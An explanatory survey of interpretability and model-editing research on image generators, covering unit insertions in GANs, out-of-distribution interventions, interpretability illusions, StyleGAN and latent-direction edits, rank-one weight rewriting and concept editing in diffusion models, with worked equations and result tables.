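The segmentation network's known errors on generated images are mostly detections of objects that are not there, rather than failures to detect objects that are, such as a door. In the distorted bedrooms, it labeled sky and buildings that were not there. Those false labels disappeared when Bau and colleagues left out units whose most strongly activating images had an FID of 55 or higher. The 2018 paper does not test the network on doors in the sky.

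The segmentation network could also mislabel the door, and a count of door pixels would then miss it. For the living-room GAN, the segmentation method's label matched the one people gave for 104 of the 154 units that both could label. Most of the other labels were close, such as "curtain" where people wrote "window".

Two observations that don't depend on segmentation make a large error unlikely. In the trace through later layers, the change was smaller near sky and trees than near buildings. A clear door in the sky would presumably change the last layers about as much as a door on a wall. In the 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues, the example of an insertion on a tree also has no visible door. But the later layers still changed somewhat near sky and trees, so a faint or partial door could escape notice.

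A direct check would be to cut doors out of generated churches, paste them onto walls and into the sky, and count how many the network labels correctly. Suppose it recognised 80% of the doors on walls but only 20% of those in the sky. If it then detected a door in 0.1% of attempts to add one to the sky by forcing units on, the true rate would be about 0.5%, assuming no false alarms, so doors in the sky would still be rare. Poor recognition could hide a common effect only if the network missed nearly every door in the sky.

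Comparing pixels before and after an insertion would be even simpler, because if no pixel changes noticeably, the insertion added no door that the network could have missed.

### Activations outside the normal range

Each forced value is ordinary for its own unit, but the generator may never produce active door units together with active sky units. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the normal activations of two units fill a disc of radius r. One normal state has the first unit at r above its central value and the second at its centre, and another has the reverse. Taking the high value from each gives a state at distance

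$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r \approx 1.41\,r$$

from the centre, which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem. In such a box, any normal value of one unit can occur with any normal value of the others.

If the generator never activates door units and sky units together, the door experiment can't avoid unusual states, because forcing door units on in the sky creates a combination that the generator does not normally produce.

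Grant and colleagues also tested three common kinds of intervention in language models. They compared normal and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another. For all three interventions, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of normal activations. They add that this does not by itself make the methods or their conclusions wrong. A change is harmless to many conclusions if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead if it activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

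Their example of a misleading change is a small network with three hidden units, whose activations add up to a score. A positive score means class A. The intervention takes an input from class B and adds the average difference between the two classes:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
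| Class B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention appears to work because both altered inputs count as class A, but the first one's score comes entirely from unit 3, which is never active for a normal input of either class.

When forcing door units on adds a door to a wall, the door could appear through a route that the generator never uses by itself. When it adds no door to the sky, this might be because of the sky's content or because later layers handle any sufficiently strange combination poorly. The test can't separate these explanations because forcing door units on probably creates a more unusual state in the sky than on a wall, since walls sometimes have doors.

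An experimenter could test whether strangeness alone explains the failures in the sky by making wall insertions equally strange, for example by also changing units unrelated to doors, walls or sky. If doors still appeared on those walls, strangeness alone would not explain the failures.

### Can distance reveal a misleading intervention?

Measuring how far a forced state lies from normal activations may not reveal whether it produces its effect by an unusual route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not affect the models' ordinary answers. After about 1.4 million interventions, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and see which successful interventions had depended on them.

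Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by how often it placed a success that needed a hidden pathway farther from normal activations than a genuine success. Guessing would score 0.5. Two common measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 on a pronoun task and no more than 0.62 on any task, so the hidden-pathway successes were often closer to normal than the genuine ones. They suggest that a hidden pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking shift change the decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger shift.

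Their own test instead repeats the intervention while holding each unit in later layers within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. The door insertion starts as this harder case, because each of its forced values is normal on its own.

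In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied on later units being out of range, which is somewhat reassuring. But on Liu and Chen's planted pathways, the same test caught 80% to 94% of the cases with out-of-range units and no more than 2.6% of those with unusual combinations. Misleading combinations could therefore be more common than the test suggests. Image generators may also differ from language models in this respect.

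As Grant and colleagues stress, how much the strangeness of a forced state matters depends on the conclusion. If forcing the units on at some location adds no door, that result holds however strange the state is. The strangeness does matter for the claim that the generator normally keeps doors out of the sky by suppressing door signals, because that claim is about ordinary generation. The claim also requires evidence that door signals occur in the sky during ordinary generation.

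### What a null result leaves open

Even a perfect record of failure would not prove that success is impossible. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Locations in the same image are not independent, so it is safer to count images than locations. If no door appeared in the sky in any of 10,000 images, the success rate per image would probably be below 0.03%. This limit would apply only to the tested units, layer and strength. Repeating the same insertion in more images would not test other ways of inserting a door.

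Forcing door units on in the sky doesn't add a door, but this doesn't show that the units have no causal role, since the same units add doors to walls. An experimenter who tested them only in the sky might have concluded that they had nothing to do with doors.

Effects carry over between contexts in some networks. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* reports a test on two groups of attention heads, components that move information between words, in GPT-2 small. The test held a later head's output fixed at chosen values and changed an earlier head's output. In a typical run, the later head's effect changed by 2.62% of its usual size on average, although the largest single change was 17.4%. By contrast, the effect of door units almost vanishes when they are switched on in sky instead of wall. Whether an effect carries over can therefore be known only by measuring it in both contexts.

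A door that appears only at extreme strength is hard to interpret, which limits what an experimenter can learn by raising the strength after a null result. *Why Steering Works* (2026), which studies language models, assumes that stronger changes push activations further from their normal range and make the output less reliable. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that pushing a language model's activations in a straight line tended to give unnatural predictions, while following the curve of its normal activations worked better. Instead of multiplying k by ever larger numbers, an experimenter could copy the activations of faint, ordinary and prominent doors from generated churches.

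### What a positive result leaves open

A successful intervention can also mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output depends only on the third.

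Suppose the input is 1, and an experimenter copies activations from a run where it was 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Changing the input to 5 would have produced the same output, but here the third unit, which normally carries the input, has not changed. Instead, the difference in the first unit has activated the second, which is normally dormant.

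Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report finding it in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model chooses which of two names completes a sentence. Changing one learned direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Replacing all of that layer's activations did not reduce the preference.

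In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. They also show that a genuine mechanism can fail the test. They test the tiny network's third unit by removing the part of its direction that has no effect on the output. Copying along the rest gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

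The tiny network cannot show whether the test is sound, though. The same calculation leaves the misleading direction with 40% of its effect, more than it leaves the genuine one. The result also depends on scaling. Makelov and colleagues define their interventions using directions of length 1, and if the remaining part is rescaled to that length, both directions keep their full effect. Rescaling removes the loss here because only one direction in this network can affect the output, whereas Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger.

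They also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, where the intervention changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so a part that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

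Later evidence partly supports both sides. Liu and Chen planted easily detected pathways in models, then used optimisation to find an effective direction. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of that direction's successes came mainly from the planted pathways, so optimisation can find misleading pathways where they exist. Liu and Chen's results for unmodified models give less reason to think such pathways are common.

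The same risk applies to the 2018 door units, because the optimisation that selected them could have favoured units that create doors through an unusual mechanism. This is less likely given the similar results in 2020 with units chosen by overlap.

Overlap can also mislead in networks that mix information across the whole picture. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied learned activation patterns in an image-recognition network. One pattern, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor, although spilled pills elsewhere in the picture triggered it. This is a greater concern for diffusion models with self-attention than for the church generator, which mixes information only between neighbouring locations at each layer.

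To show that the generator normally uses its door units, an experimenter would also need to ablate them where it has drawn a door without intervention. If the door disappeared, the generator was probably using them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of evidence: restoring a behaviour, destroying it by ablation, reproducing it with a simpler mechanism, and checking that the result holds on new examples.

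### What a sound report contains

A report on door insertions should give the effect separately for each context, with the number of images and locations used to measure it. It should also show how much the effect varies within a context.

An experiment that forces units on should test a range of strengths, using the same range in every context. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* reports that in 105 of 185 runs, changing two components together appeared to miss something that changing one at a time could detect. Once the ranges of strengths matched, this happened in only nine runs. The experiment should also include a measure of image quality at each strength, so that readers can tell an added door from a degraded image.

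For comparison, the experimenter would need to force on 20 random units at the same walls and patches of sky, matched to the door units for the size of the change. If the random units altered the sky but the door units did not, that would suggest the failure is specific to doors. If neither altered the sky, that part of the picture might be insensitive to small insertions. The experimenter could also force on units for something that can appear against the sky, such as a dome. If a dome appeared there, that would at least show that the method can detect a successful insertion.

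The segmentation network's results should be checked against a second measure. Pixel differences would reveal changes the network misses, and people who did not know which units were on could say whether they saw a door. Testing both methods on images with doors pasted into the sky would show how many doors each one misses.

Finally, the report should say how unusual each forced state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language-model outputs, offers one way to do this. It compares altered activations with the mean μ and covariance Σ of normal ones, using the Mahalanobis distance:

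$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

The library flags any distance above 2 by default. That would be far too low for all 512 units at a church location, because even normal activations with a bell-shaped distribution would typically lie about √512 ≈ 23 from the mean. A better threshold would come from generated churches that the experimenter had not used to estimate μ and Σ. The library also classes an unusual state as harmless if its effect is small, so every failed insertion in the sky would automatically count as harmless. Experimenters should therefore report the distance and the number of units in later layers that leave their normal range, whether or not a door appears.

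## Editing styles, latent directions and weights in GANs

Switching on door units overwrites a few activations at one location in one picture. Researchers also make broader edits to generators, and what counts as context differs from one kind of edit to another:

| What the experimenter edits | What the edit reaches | What still decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen units at one location | That location and its surroundings | The other units there and the neighbouring locations |
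| The scale of one unit | The whole picture | Where the unit is already active |
| The numbers a picture starts from | The whole picture, through many units at once | Everything else those numbers specify |
| The weights of a layer | Every picture | Which locations have activations that match the edited rule |

### How StyleGAN scales its units

In the church GAN, the random numbers enter only at the first layer. StyleGAN first passes them through a small network, which turns them into a list of 512 numbers called w, and then feeds w to every layer. In StyleGAN2, each layer computes one *style* value per unit from w and multiplies the unit's activations by it at every location. As *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* points out, multiplying the convolution weights that read the unit has the same effect:

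$$\theta'_{ijk} = s_i\,\theta_{ijk}, \qquad \theta''_{ijk} = \frac{\theta'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}\theta'^{\,2}_{ijk} + \epsilon}}$$

Here θ is a convolution weight, $s_i$ is the style of input unit i, j is the output unit, and k is the position within the 3 by 3 block. A style can amplify a unit tenfold or more, so the second step scales the weights back to keep the output at a normal size. That step relies on the expected statistics of the activations instead of measuring them in each picture, so it adds no dependence on what the picture shows.

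A style edit multiplies a unit's activation, whereas an insertion overwrites it. In an invented example, a door unit has an activation of 3 on a wall and 0 in the sky. Doubling its style gives 6 on the wall and still 0 in the sky, while an insertion sets both to k. A style edit therefore depends on context from the start, because it mostly strengthens a signal where one already exists, and it is poorly suited to adding a door in the sky.

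### Single style channels

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied what individual style values control. A StyleGAN2 that makes 1024 by 1024 pixel faces has 9,088 of these values. The 3,040 that affect only the conversion to colours had no local effects. For each of the other 6,048, they computed which pixels would change if the value changed slightly, and compared those pixels with a segmentation of the face. They counted a value as local if the pixels it changed overlapped most with the same region, such as hair or mouth, in most of 1,000 images, and with any other region at most half as often.

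By this test, 1,871 channels were local in the face model (30.9%), 913 in a car model (15.3%) and 421 in a bedroom model (7.8%). The style value applies to the whole picture, so the effect is probably local because the unit is active in only one kind of place.

Wu and colleagues also scored how closely each number corresponds to a single attribute, such as a smile or grey hair, on a scale where 1 is best. Style values scored 0.75, compared with 0.54 for the numbers in w and 0.31 for the original random numbers. But for 10 of 26 attributes, they found no single channel that changed the attribute cleanly. One was "young", which no single channel could cover because age is associated with wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, and each of those had its own channel.

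To measure side effects, they introduced *attribute dependency*. They pushed each image toward a target attribute t until a classifier's score for t had changed by a set amount, and then recorded how much the scores for the other attributes had changed:

$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\neq t}\frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

Here $\Delta l_i$ is the size of the change in the score for attribute i, $\sigma(l_i)$ is that score's usual spread, and k is the number of other attributes. Single style channels had fewer side effects than two earlier methods for all three attributes tested (gender, grey hair and lipstick).

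Attribute dependency doesn't measure whether an edit fails in some contexts. Wu and colleagues left out any image where their search found no strength that produced the required change, so if an edit did nothing to a certain kind of face, those images would not count against it. The classifiers also depend on context. The lipstick classifier could score a man wearing lipstick as if he wore none, just as a segmentation network might miss a door in the sky.

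### Directions that work on some pictures only

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, edited w itself. They generated many values of w and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the values vary most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix V, an edit is

$$w' = w + Vx$$

where x sets how far to move along each direction. An edit can also use w′ in some layers and leave w in the rest. For example, one direction changed both head rotation and apparent gender, but it gave a purer rotation when applied only to the first three layers.

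Some edits still had side effects. Making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road, while making it more of a family car tended to put it in woods or city streets. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that this reflects the backgrounds in marketing photographs. The car edit succeeds and the setting changes to match, whereas switching on door units in the sky fails to add a door.

Härkönen and colleagues also found "disallowed combinations". An edit that adds wrinkles to adult faces had no significant effect on a child's face. Edits for makeup and lipstick changed faces that looked female but did little or nothing to faces that looked male. These are the closest parallels to the missing door, although the researchers judged them by eye and did not count how often these cases occurred.

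Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, provide measurements of a similar effect. They looked for one direction d in the random numbers z that imitates a simple image edit, such as shifting the picture or adding red:

$$d^* = \arg\min_d \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(z+\alpha d),\ \mathrm{edit}(G(z),\alpha)\big)\big]$$

Here α is the strength of the edit, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two pictures. The researchers learned each direction across the classes of BigGAN and then tested it on individual classes. The direction for redness recoloured jellyfish but left goldfinches yellow. Another direction turned red sports cars blue but could not recolour fire engines.

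Jahanian and colleagues measured how much the edit changed the appearance of pictures in each pair of classes, using 200 samples per class. It changed pictures of jellyfish more than pictures of goldfinches (t = 20.77) and pictures of sports cars more than pictures of fire engines (t = 6.84; both p < 0.001). The measure counts any visible change, including in the background, so the evidence that the object's own colour stayed fixed comes from the example pictures.

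Their explanation is that sports cars come in many colours in the training photographs, while nearly all fire engines are red. They partly tested this idea by adding shifted, zoomed or recoloured copies of the training pictures, which made larger edits possible. This supports a link between variety in the data and the range of an edit, though it doesn't show that including blue fire engines would have been enough.

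Jahanian and colleagues could also shift the main object's most common position from the middle of the picture to between 0.3 and 0.7 of its width or height, but beyond a certain point the pictures became unrealistic. When they moved a daisy down, the generator filled the space above it with sky, and when they moved it up, grass appeared below. A latent edit lets the surroundings change along with the object, whereas inserting an object at one location largely prevents this.

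### A layer as a memory

Editing weights changes how a layer responds to activations, instead of changing the activations themselves. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau and colleagues base this kind of edit on their view of a convolutional layer as a memory. The key k, which holds a location's activations, describes the local context, and the value v, which is the layer's response, specifies what to draw there. In one layer they describe, a key has 512 numbers, and a value has 2,304, for 256 output units in a 3 by 3 block. Leaving aside the nonlinear steps, the weights W turn one into the other:

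$$v = Wk$$

Suppose the columns of a matrix K are the keys that occur in ordinary pictures, and the columns of V are the matching values. There are far more keys than numbers in a key, so the layer can't store every pair exactly. Bau and colleagues assume that the trained weights $W_0$ are the best compromise, in the sense that they minimise $\lVert V - WK\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

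$$W_0KK^\top = VK^\top$$

An editor now wants the key $k_*$ for the top of a tower to produce the value $v_*$ for a treetop, while everything else changes as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with a constraint:

$$W_1 = \arg\min_W \lVert V - WK\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W_1k_* = v_*$$

The standard way to include the constraint is to introduce a list of multipliers Λ, one for each number in the value. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

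$$W_1KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Write C for $KK^\top$, which records how strongly each pair of units tends to be active together. Subtracting the equation for $W_0$ leaves $(W_1 - W_0)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since C is symmetric,

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

The added matrix has *rank one*, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single list of numbers, $C^{-1}k_*$. This list depends only on the context to be edited and on C. The new object enters only through Λ, which the constraint determines:

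$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Substituting this back shows what the edit does to any other key k:

$$W_1k - W_0k = (v_* - W_0k_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The bracketed term is the full change from tower to tree, and the fraction is the share of that change the context k receives. The fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key the edit does not affect.

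### A worked example with two units

A made-up layer has two input units, one for stone and one for the top of a tower. A wall has the key (1, 0) and a tower top has the key (1, 1). For each key, the layer gives a value, which is also two numbers, for how much stone and how much tree to draw. At first, both keys give the value (1, 0), which is all stone. The aim is to change the tower top's value to (0, 1), which is all tree.

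If the layer's memory contains one wall and one tower top, then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Lambda = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

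The update's effect depends only on the second unit. Both keys include stone, so stone doesn't distinguish them, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ removes it. A simpler update would use $k_*$ itself as the direction. The table compares the two updates and adds a gable with the key (1, 0.5), which was not in the memory.

| Context | Before the edit | Plain update | Update with C⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower top (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
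| Wall (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Gable (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The plain update turns half of every wall into tree. The update with $C^{-1}$ does not change walls, but it still changes gables, because a gable partly matches a tower top. Adding the gable to the memory reduces the gable's share of the change from 50% to 40%, but the wall then changes by 20% in the opposite direction. With two units, no update can change the tower top and preserve both the wall and the gable. A real key has hundreds of numbers, which gives far more room to separate contexts, but a generator also draws far more than three kinds of place.

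### Trees on towers

A real layer also includes nonlinear steps, so the formula for Λ no longer gives the exact answer. Bau and colleagues keep the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ and find Λ by gradient descent. To make an edit in their interface, a user proceeds as follows:

1. Copy an object, such as a treetop, from one generated picture. The layer's output there supplies the new value.
2. Paste it onto a place in another picture, such as the top of a tower. The layer's input there supplies the key.
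3. Mark similar places in a few more pictures, which sets the direction of the update and so determines where else the change applies.

The calculation takes about eight seconds. The generator then draws treetops on towers in new pictures. A related edit put hats on horses, although the training photographs contained no horses with hats.

In a quantitative test, Bau and colleagues edited the seventh convolutional layer of a StyleGAN2 church generator to replace domes with trees. They counted the dome pixels that became tree across 10,000 pictures, using the same segmentation network as in the door experiments. They measured change elsewhere in each picture with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, where 0 means identical.

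| What they allowed to change | Dome pixels turned into tree | Change elsewhere (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, set from several pictures | 48.65% | 0.03 |
| The same, with Λ optimised directly | 59.43% | 0.13 |
| One direction, set from a single picture | 39.72% | 0.03 |
| All the weights of the layer | 41.32% | 0.45 |
| All the weights of the generator | 10.16% | 0.31 |

Changing more weights made the edit worse. When all the weights could change, training could reproduce the few examples without learning a rule that held for other domes, and it disturbed the rest of the picture more. Replacing domes with spires was easier and changed 92.03% of dome pixels, with an LPIPS of 0.02 elsewhere. The figure for trees may be lower partly because the segmentation network could mislabel a tree in such an unusual place.

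Bau and colleagues also compared the method with ablation. Some of this generator's pictures contain text that resembles the watermarks on stock photographs. Among 1,000 pictures, 64 had text in the middle and 26 had text at the bottom. Ablating the 30 units most associated with the text removed all of it from the middle but left it at the bottom of six pictures. Ablating 60 units still left text at the bottom of four pictures and began to alter the buildings. A rank-one edit removed all the text with few other changes.

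### Why a weight edit can work where an insertion fails

Switching on door units in the sky gives the next layer an unusual key, which it processes with its existing weights. A weight edit keeps the usual key and changes the layer's output for it. At least within the edited layer, it therefore doesn't matter whether the old output came from missing support or active suppression.

The weight edit also supplies more information than a door insertion. It copies its new value from a place where the generator drew a tree, so it specifies the whole pattern that the next layer normally receives for a treetop. A door insertion sets only 20 of a location's 512 values. Part of the weight edit's advantage might therefore come from copying a complete pattern rather than from changing the weights. Copying the same pattern directly into the activations of one picture would show how much.

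Trees on towers are also an easier case than doors in the sky. Treetops often appear against the sky in photographs, so the combination that reaches the later layers is unusual only where the tree meets the tower, while a door surrounded by sky is unusual along every edge.

Bau and colleagues combined an insertion with a weight edit in a kitchen GAN of the same design as the church generator. Switching on window units in this GAN adds windows to a wall, and reflections then appear on shiny tables elsewhere in the room. The researchers took 15 pairs of scenes that differed in whether they had bright windows, and searched for a rank-one change to one layer that would swap bright and dim reflections. After the change to layer 6, adding windows made the reflections weaker. The window units still produced windows, but the weights that determined their effect on the tables had changed.

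The same approach could test why no door appears in the sky. An experimenter could force the door units on at a patch of sky, use the resulting activations as $k_*$, and copy $v_*$ from a door in a wall. If forcing the units on in new patches of sky then produced a door, the original failure would be mainly due to how that layer processes the combination of door and sky activations. If it did not, later layers or neighbouring locations would have to be involved.

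### The cost of changing a rule

A weight edit affects every picture the generator makes. Any location whose key partly matches $k_*$ receives part of the change, as the gable does in the worked example. If the experimenter used plain sky as the key, doors would fill the sky. Using sky with the door units on as the key should confine the edit to skies where someone forces those units on, but only if the update can separate that key from ordinary sky.

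Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) show in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* that if $k_*$ has a component that no combination of the keys in C can produce, the update can't fully separate $k_*$ from the existing keys and may disturb other associations. With enough varied keys this would rarely happen, but C may still be poorly estimated for uncommon combinations, and door units active in the sky are probably one of these. Yang and colleagues also found that the best layer to edit varies from case to case, so a failed edit at one layer is weak evidence about the others.

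The harmful side effects of an edit are easier to measure in image classifiers, because a classifier's errors can be counted. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) applied the same rank-one update to a network that often failed to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van, replaced the road with snow, and edited a layer so that the snow produced the activations for road. Recognition improved for several other kinds of vehicle too, whereas ordinary further training on the same example did not help.

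Treating snow as road could harm categories where snow is informative, such as skis. On 246 test photographs that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three more errors. In a larger set of tests with artificially altered objects, edits based on three examples from one category often corrected more than 20% of the errors in other categories. Further training usually caused more errors in those categories than it fixed.

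### Editing assumptions in text-to-image models

A text-to-image model fills in whatever a prompt leaves out, so a request for roses usually produces red ones. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) describes TIME, a method for changing such defaults. Given the prompts "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses", TIME edits the model so that the first prompt also produces blue roses.

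TIME edits the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion, which carry information from the prompt to the picture. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector c. One matrix, $W_K$, helps determine which locations use the word, and another, $W_V$, determines what the word contributes there. Both matrices act only on the text, so the edit is the same at every location and denoising step. The wording of the prompt is now the context that matters most.

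For each matrix W, TIME finds a new matrix W′ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W' - W\rVert^2$$

where the $c_i$ are the word vectors from the first prompt, the $v_i^*$ are the outputs for the same words in the second prompt, and λ limits the change. The exact solution is

$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

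With a single word, this simplifies to

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wc)\,c^\top}{\lambda + \lVert c\rVert^2}$$

This is the plain update from the worked example, slightly weakened by λ. It does not use C, so it does not separate the edited word from others with similar vectors. As expected, the edit spreads to related words.

Orgad and colleagues tested TIME on 104 edits, such as making dogs green. They used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, to decide whether each picture matched the old or new description better. The edit succeeded for 88.1% of pictures from the edited prompt and 69.0% from related prompts, such as "a puppy". For prompts that should not have changed, such as "a cat", the share of correct pictures fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. Making the model draw more women as software developers also made it draw more women as CEOs.

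TIME also depends on what the model can already generate. Its success on an edit correlated at 0.73 with the unedited model's success when the prompt explicitly described the desired result. Like the rank-one edits in GANs, TIME mostly connects an existing object or attribute to a new context.

### How far these edits reach

CLIP's comparison can overstate success, because a green picture with no dog in it may still be closer to "a green dog" than to "a dog". In *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) retested 24 of the edits, counting each as a success only if a vision-language model confirmed that the subject was present and that the picture matched the new description.

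| Prompts | After TIME | Unedited model, asked for the new version | TIME as a share of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | 71.2% | 78.8% | 90% |
| Related prompts from the original test | 38.1% | 57.1% | 67% |
| Newly written scenes | 28.0% | 40.4% | 69% |

The unedited model also struggles to draw the new version in unfamiliar scenes, so the edit accounts for only part of the decline. But TIME also falls further behind the unedited model when the prompt changes. Measured by CLIP alone, TIME's success rate on the new scenes would have been 55.1%, almost twice the stricter figure.

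Protecting other concepts reduces the spread of an edit. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced a successor to TIME that also has an exact solution. Gao and colleagues tested it with and without a list of prompts to preserve. The list raised the share of correct pictures for neighbouring subjects from 73.0% to 86.8%, while success on the new scenes barely changed, from 21.5% to 20.8%.

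Gao and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, write a separate editing program for each of the 24 edits. Every program removed the update's effect on a chosen set of text vectors, including the one for an empty prompt. These edits succeeded in 37.7% of pictures of new scenes and left 84.5% of pictures of neighbouring subjects correct, compared with 28.0% and 71.7% for TIME. When the language model revised its programs using CLIP-based scores, success as measured by CLIP rose by 6.2 percentage points, but success under the stricter rule fell by 9.7 points.

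Studies of *concept erasure*, which tries to stop a model from drawing something, find similar unintended effects. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing the English Springer, a breed of dog, mainly harmed closely related concepts. It also harmed two unrelated ones, bell cotes and oboes. Before the edit, the model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others. Concepts a model draws poorly may therefore be easy to disturb, even when they are unrelated to the erased one. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also reports that existing methods fail to preserve the quality of other concepts.

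An edit can also change less than intended. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that a test of erasing "car" should include narrower prompts such as "red car". In its examples, models still drew couch-like and bear-like objects after an attempt to erase couches or teddy bears and all their variants at once. Erasing the variants progressively worked better.

Later training can also weaken an edit. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited Stable Diffusion to balance the genders it drew for six professions, then trained it further on unrelated cartoon images. The edit brought the gender ratio for "CEO" from 0.88 to an even 0.50, but further training of all the weights raised it to 0.70.

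## Switching on features in diffusion models

Among diffusion models, the closest parallel to the missing door is in SDXL Turbo. Surkov and colleagues switched on learned patterns of activation, called *features*, at chosen places in a picture. Some features could create related objects even without a prompt, while others seemed to add their detail only where the scene already suited it. This evidence is mostly example pictures, so it is weaker than the evidence from 640,000 insertions in the church generator. But a diffusion model also has context that the church generator lacks, including a prompt, a denoising step and a guidance setting.

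### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model starts from pure noise. A denoising network takes the noisy picture, the current step number and the prompt, and predicts the noise. The sampler removes part of that noise and passes the result back to the same network for the next step. SDXL commonly takes 20 to 50 steps, and SDXL Turbo is a version trained to need only one to four. Both work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

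The network in both models is a U-net, which shrinks its grid along a "down" path, passes through a middle section, and enlarges the grid again along an "up" path. Skip connections carry activations from the down path straight to the up path. Along the way, 11 transformer blocks update every location of the grid by two kinds of attention and a small network that treats each location separately. In standard notation, attention gives location p the output

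$$o_p = \sum_j w_{pj}\,v_j, \qquad w_{pj} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_p\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where the query $q_p$ comes from location p, the key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ come from source j, d is the length of the query, and the weights add up to 1. In *self-attention*, the sources are all the locations in the grid. In *cross-attention*, they are the words of the prompt.

Self-attention lets a patch of sky affect a location on the far side of the picture within one block, not just its neighbours as in the church generator. The weights $w_{pj}$ also depend on the activations, so the same signal can strongly affect one location and barely affect another.

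### Why researchers edit features instead of units

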